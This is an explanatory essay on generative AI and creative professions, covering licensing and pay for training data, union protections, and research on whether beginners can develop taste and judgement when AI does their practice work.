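Most creators' organisations want AI companies to ask permission and pay before they train on copyrighted work. Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* describes a joint report in which five British bodies representing musicians, authors, performers, photographers and illustrators make this case. The report draws on about 10,000 responses, which mostly reflect the views of the bodies' own members, and proposes rules on consent, licensing, ethical use, accountability and pay. *Dream machine* reports that 88 per cent of responses to a British government consultation favoured mandatory licensing, though people with a strong interest are the most likely to answer a consultation.

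Creators disagree about licensing their work for AI. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey* reports that about 81 per cent of 13,574 surveyed members of a British authors' collecting society said they would welcome collective licensing. But PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports that 89.9 per cent of photographers surveyed had no interest in licensing their pictures for machine learning.

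Licensing may also do little for the people who are losing commissions. If AI companies paid £100 million a year and 200,000 creators shared it equally, each would get £500 a year, and many of the illustrators in the British survey had lost far more. Dividing the money according to past work would favour creators with large catalogues over beginners. Licensing can pay people for work a company took from them, but it doesn't replace wages, and a model trained entirely on licensed pictures would still compete with them for commissions. Large AI companies could also afford licences more easily than small ones.

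Mills notes that the European Union requires the makers of general-purpose AI models to publish summaries of their training data. These summaries may help an illustrator decide whether to ask for payment, but the requirement doesn't oblige anyone to pay her. Nearly all the photographers and illustrators surveyed also want labels on AI-generated work. Labels could help people who sell human-made work, since audiences tend to value it more. But somebody has to check the labels, and artists already falsely accused of using AI would have to keep proving that they didn't.

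Union contracts can deal with jobs more directly. After a strike of nearly five months, the Writers Guild of America reached an agreement with the Hollywood studios in 2023. Studios could not require writers to use AI, had to tell them if material they were given was AI-generated, and could not use an AI draft to reduce their credit or pay. This put a screenwriter who worked from an AI script in a much stronger position than an illustrator whom a client pays less to redraw an AI picture. In 2025, the performers' union SAG-AFTRA won a requirement that video-game companies get performers' consent before making digital replicas of them.

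Few visual artists can get such terms. In the study of professional artists, only 12 per cent belonged to a union, although 38 per cent worked in an industry that had one. Freelancers who find clients around the world also have trouble bargaining together, because a client who dislikes one freelancer's terms can quickly hire another. Strict rules could also push studios to hire elsewhere.

Union protections may not save every job. In Gans's model of task bundling, rules that keep a job's tasks together can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to do the automated task. For example, a studio might keep its senior writer, as the union contract requires, but use AI for the research and rough drafts her assistant used to do.

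## How do people acquire taste if AI does the practice work?

Junior writers and designers learn what is wrong with their work when a senior colleague reviews it. For example, a junior designer draws thirty logos, and the creative director rejects twenty-eight and explains why. After a few years, the junior can predict most of the rejections. If AI draws the logos, the director still gets two good ones, but no junior learns from the rejections.

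The *AI & Creativity Report 2026* from D&AD, the British awards body for design and advertising, sums up this worry as "The work was the training". Creative Boom's *D&AD has a stark message for creatives* quotes another line from the report, "The repetition was the curriculum", which refers to the layouts, first drafts and mockups that juniors used to make. If D&AD is right, AI could make good judgement more valuable now and scarcer later, because juniors would lose the work that develops it.

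The programmer Christine Lemmer-Webber argues in *But where does taste come from?* (August 2026) that taste has to come from practice. People try something they expect to like and find that they don't, or they work around a weakness until it becomes their style. Lemmer-Webber says that Steve Jobs and Rick Rubin, often cited by people who hope to live by taste alone, both directed people who had exceptional taste themselves. Rubin is a record producer known more for his ear than his playing. When a producer tells a great guitarist that a take isn't working, the guitarist's own judgement shapes the next one. A language model given the same feedback produces something close to the average of its training data, so the user has to supply all the taste.

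Trained readers preferred GPT-4o's prose to human writers' prose after researchers fine-tuned the model on a single author's work, so "average" is too strong. But that result arguably supports Lemmer-Webber's argument, because the taste came from authors who had spent decades writing.

Lemmer-Webber also thinks AI tools can damage taste that people already have, by making them "nose-blind" to bad writing. The example is a blogger whose post about taste struck many readers as AI-written. The blogger reread it, was appalled, and said they had absorbed the cadence of AI text without noticing, by reading it every day for a year. This is one person's account, but researchers can test for the kind of harm it describes.

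### The beginner's gap

Ira Glass, host of the American radio programme *This American Life*, tells beginners that people go into creative work because they have good taste, and that their own work disappoints them for the first few years because they can tell it isn't good enough. He advises them to keep making things until their skill catches up with their taste.

If Glass is right, beginners already have taste that they didn't get from making things. They presumably got it from reading, watching or listening to a lot. AI then seems very useful to them. A film student who can see that a shot is dull but doesn't know how to light a better one could use AI to get the better shot today.

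But disappointment also makes beginners practise. A student whose first AI logo looks professional may not feel any, and may never develop a better eye. It is also easier to see that a piece is wrong than to see what would improve it. In the *Bicycles* model's terms, Glass's beginner has payoff judgement but little opportunity judgement, which is the kind that reliably becomes more valuable as tools improve. Glass is describing people who felt the gap and kept going, whereas beginners with poor taste may be happy with their early work.

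### Playing the piano and listening to it

Experiments on music can compare practice with exposure unusually cleanly. *Rhythmic and melodic deviations in musical sequences recruit different cortical areas* describes an experiment in which non-musicians were randomly assigned either to learn a sequence on the piano or to listen. Each listener heard all of one player's training sessions and judged whether the sequence was correct, so both groups heard the same notes. The players' brain response to an unexpected note grew stronger, but the listeners' did not.

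*How Musical Training Shapes the Adult Brain*, a review, reports that the training in one such study consisted of eight 25-minute sessions over two weeks. It also describes a later experiment by Paraskevopoulos and colleagues, with eight 58-minute sessions, in which, again, people who played changed more than people who only listened and watched. Lappe, Trainor and colleagues (2011) applied the same design to rhythm in *Cortical Plasticity Induced by Short-Term Multimodal Musical Rhythm Training*.

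These studies partly support Lemmer-Webber. Playing seems to train something like the delicacy of Hume's wine tasters, and faster than listening does. However, a stronger brain response to a wrong note isn't taste, since a pianist may hear every mistake in a performance and still not know which of two pieces is worth playing.

De Freitas and colleagues review studies of online design contests, some of which let designers see the leading entries. Entries in those contests were better on average but less original than in contests where designers couldn't see each other's work. Designers seem to learn what works from strong examples while also copying their surface features. Students who spend an hour a day on Pinterest could well learn what works and pick up the habit of copying.

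De Freitas and colleagues describe a possible remedy in which designers see AI-made variants of the winning designs instead of the originals. The variants keep the composition and motifs but change the visual execution, which leaves less surface detail to copy. But contests measure what designers produce, and a designer could improve her entries without getting better at judging other people's.

### When the help stops

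In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024) tested how well people create on their own after AI has helped them. In their first experiment, 460 people had two minutes per object to invent unusual uses for objects such as a tyre or a shoe. For the first three objects, some saw seven ideas from GPT-4o, some saw seven strategies for finding ideas, and the rest worked alone. Everyone then played the game Snake for a minute before tackling a fourth object without help.

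People who had received strategies were now less original than those who had worked alone throughout, and each person's ideas were more similar to one another. People who had received ready-made ideas did not differ reliably from those who had worked alone.

The second experiment gave 640 people puzzles in which one word links three others, as "book" links "shelf", "log" and "worm". Those who had received hints from the AI scored 10.6 percentage points lower on the later puzzles than those who had never had help, though the true gap could be from about 3 to 19 points. Again, people who had received answers instead of hints did about as well as the unaided group.

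Coaching did the harm in these experiments, so they don't show that AI makes people less creative in general. This is surprising, because many teachers would expect hints to teach more than answers. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the coached groups may have been tired from the extra reading, or may have come to depend on the hints. The experiments also tested only a few minutes of help, so they can't show what years of it would do.

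A model trained on human ratings scored GPT-4o's ideas 3.25 out of 5 for originality, nearly half a point higher than the ideas submitted by the people who saw them. Either these people didn't recognise the better ideas, or they preferred to use their own.

In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) followed 61 college students for longer. ChatGPT improved the students' creative work over five days, but their performance returned to its baseline when they worked without it on the seventh and thirtieth days. They had neither gained nor lost lasting skill, but their ideas remained similar to one another's even without ChatGPT.

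This finding needs to be replicated because the study had so few students, but it fits the blogger's story. It also resembles fixation, in which seeing examples constrains people's later thinking. PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* describes a review of AI and idea diversity in which De Rooij and Biskjaer make the same comparison. Fixation is hard for people to correct in themselves. De Freitas and colleagues report that asking a language model to make its ideas more varied works quite well, whereas asking a person to do so has almost no effect.

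### Learning from a machine's example

The best evidence that AI can teach comes from *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025). In one experiment, 2,238 people took a short lesson in five principles of clear professional writing. Some then spent about four minutes rewriting a cover letter with an AI tool that applied the principles, some rewrote it alone, and some didn't practise. Finally, everyone rewrote a different letter without AI.

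People who had practised with the tool scored 0.38 standard deviations higher than those who had practised alone, although they had typed about a quarter as much. The advantage was just as large the next day, when those who had practised alone did no better than those who hadn't practised at all. Their four minutes of practice, followed by one AI-generated suggestion for improvement, had taught them almost nothing beyond the lesson, which complicates the idea that practice builds judgement.

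In another of these experiments, 49 professional editors with an average of 25 years' experience gave some participants personal feedback. People who practised with AI later scored 0.20 standard deviations higher than those who received the editors' feedback, though readers were equally willing to interview either group. In a further experiment, people who only looked at a letter the AI had rewritten improved as much as those who had practised with the AI.

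The lesson may not apply to taste. The scores measured how well a letter followed the same five principles the tool applied, so one good example showed people most of what they needed. Nobody can write down five principles that make a short story good. A junior who studies one AI logo learns what that logo looks like, but not why a different client would need a different one.

Studies in other fields have found that AI can help or hurt learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that undergraduates who studied a new topic with AI scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on a test, and the gain was still there a week later. Part of the reason was that they spent less time writing and more time looking for information. But *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study in which doctors became worse at colonoscopies after continuous exposure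 to AI assistance. It also reports that programmers who learned with AI understood and debugged code less well, especially if they used AI passively. Together, these studies suggest that the effect depends on whether AI frees learners to do more of the thinking or does the thinking for them. None followed designers or writers through the years in which people usually develop taste.

### Good judges who don't make things

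Maxwell Perkins edited F. Scott Fitzgerald and Ernest Hemingway without publishing a novel of his own. Many respected curators don't paint, and many film producers have never directed. If they can judge well, perhaps a junior designer who only reviews AI-generated logos can also learn to judge well.

But these people have had a lot of practice at judging. An editor reads a manuscript, asks for changes, sees whether they helped, and a year later finds out what readers thought. A junior who picks logos gets the same education only if somebody tells her which picks were wrong. Even then, practice doesn't guarantee good judgment. Berg's circus managers judged acts for a living and still did no better than ordinary observers.

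Older technologies also removed the need for some manual skills, but people still needed judgement. In It's Nice That, Andrew Shea describes the California job case, a wooden tray of metal letters that typesetters spent years learning to use by touch. That skill has gone, but designers still need to judge type. Photography let people make a likeness without drawing, and sampling let musicians build a song from old records without playing an instrument.

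Photographers and sampling producers still make many attempts and reject most of them. A photographer decides where to stand and when to press the shutter, and she sees the results in the picture. An image generator fills in whatever its user leaves unspecified. Someone who types one sentence therefore gets very little practice, but spending a day changing the light, angle and expression may give them nearly as much as a photographer gets.

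AI also lets beginners compare more versions, and Hume thought a critic needed to make comparisons. One architecture student in *Gen-AI-tecture* (2026) normally stopped after two or three room layouts but tried five or six with AI. Another said the AI had found new combinations, "but I still had to decide what really works for the brief". The study relied on students' accounts of how the tool had helped them and did not test whether their judgement improved.

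### Who pays for a beginner's mistakes?

Even if every studio agrees that juniors need practice, each would rather another studio paid for it. Suppose a junior designer earns $35,000 a year, and her director spends $20,000 worth of time correcting her work. AI can now produce most of what she used to draw.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the junior's drafts | $60,000 | $10,000 |
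| Her pay | $35,000 | $35,000 |
| Director's time | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Agency's yearly result | +$5,000 | −$45,000 |

Training her for two years now costs the agency $90,000. If she then becomes a director who brings in $150,000 more than she costs, training her is still a good investment. But if there is an even chance that a rival hires her first, the agency can expect only $75,000 and won't train her. The industry then loses a director worth more than her training would have cost.

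In principle, the junior could pay for the training herself, since she benefits from it. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, explains why that often fails. Beginners have little money, and a bank can't repossess their expertise if they don't repay a loan. So they have to offer their work in exchange for training, and AI has made that work less valuable. In the example, the agency would break even only if the junior worked for free and also paid it $10,000 a year.

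Ide's model also shows how training can get worse even when no junior loses a job. Suppose six of ten graduates start at the best studio and four at ordinary ones. AI then lets the best studio manage with two, and the ordinary studios hire the four it no longer needs. All ten are employed, but only two now learn from the best director. Ide assumes that juniors end up exactly as good as their mentors, which exaggerates the damage. AI could also save the best directors so much time that they take on more projects and more juniors, although Ide thinks the early evidence better fits the case in which they take on fewer juniors.

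*The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (Lovett, 2026) compares a profession's experts to a shared pasture. A firm that cuts a junior post keeps all the savings, while every firm that hires from the same pool shares the loss. The damage takes years to appear because the existing experts still work well. Lovett presents this as a prediction, not an observed effect. Under-25s make up a smaller share of British agency staff than they did three years ago, but according to Creative Boom, only 8 per cent of agencies directly blame AI for staff cuts.

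Lovett expects the problem to be worst where schools can't replace experience at work, and where no licensing body can insist on training. Designers need no licence, but they have design schools, so they may be better protected than people in some other professions. The argument also assumes AI will keep needing expert supervision. If AI becomes a good enough judge of ordinary logos, the industry will need fewer directors and can train fewer without running short.

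### What studios and schools are trying

D&AD wants agencies to rebuild junior jobs around critique and cultural awareness. This would keep juniors close to the decisions, but the piano experiments suggest they would learn more if they also made things. The order may matter too, since Lira and colleagues note research in which people learned more by trying a task before turning to AI than by using AI first. A studio could ask a junior to draw three logos by hand, then rank them against the AI's best and defend her ranking to the director.

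Somebody would have to pay for the director's time. D&AD also reports that 70 per cent of agencies haven't changed what they charge although AI has made the work faster, and says the gain has gone to clients. If so, those agencies have no savings from AI to spend on juniors.

*Dream machine* lists several public and institutional schemes, including fellowships from Sundance Collab, new courses at the University of Wisconsin–Stout, and the British government's free AI training. It argues that these teach people to use AI and don't replace an apprenticeship in film or design. Film schools and broadcasters are trying to fit more training into less time because they expect graduates to spend fewer years learning on the job. Some American states are attaching training credits to their incentives for AI investment. These credits come closest to solving the economic problem, since public money can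 pay for training that no single firm wants to fund, but only if they pay for learning the craft.

Design schools can also set work that AI can't do for students. In the Singapore course that Huang and Poon studied, teams had to visit a real place, such as a clinic or a food market, and observe or interview the people who used it. Students used what they saw there to catch mistakes in the AI's suggestions. The course had no comparison group, so nobody knows whether its students became better judges than they would have in an ordinary studio class.

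At the Politecnico di Milano, 31 per cent of the design students surveyed felt that they had lost ownership or creative agency when they used AI. *A study of GenAI usage by Design Students* (2026) treats this as reassuringly low, because students said they corrected the AI's output and used it mainly to get started or for repetitive tasks. But 63 per cent used it to save time, and fewer than 30 per cent to improve the quality of their work. If students used to learn through repetition, repetitive tasks may be the wrong ones to hand over. Drawing forty layouts for a banner could teach a student a lot about design, while resizing one banner for forty websites probably teaches her very little. A student in a hurry might call both repetitive.
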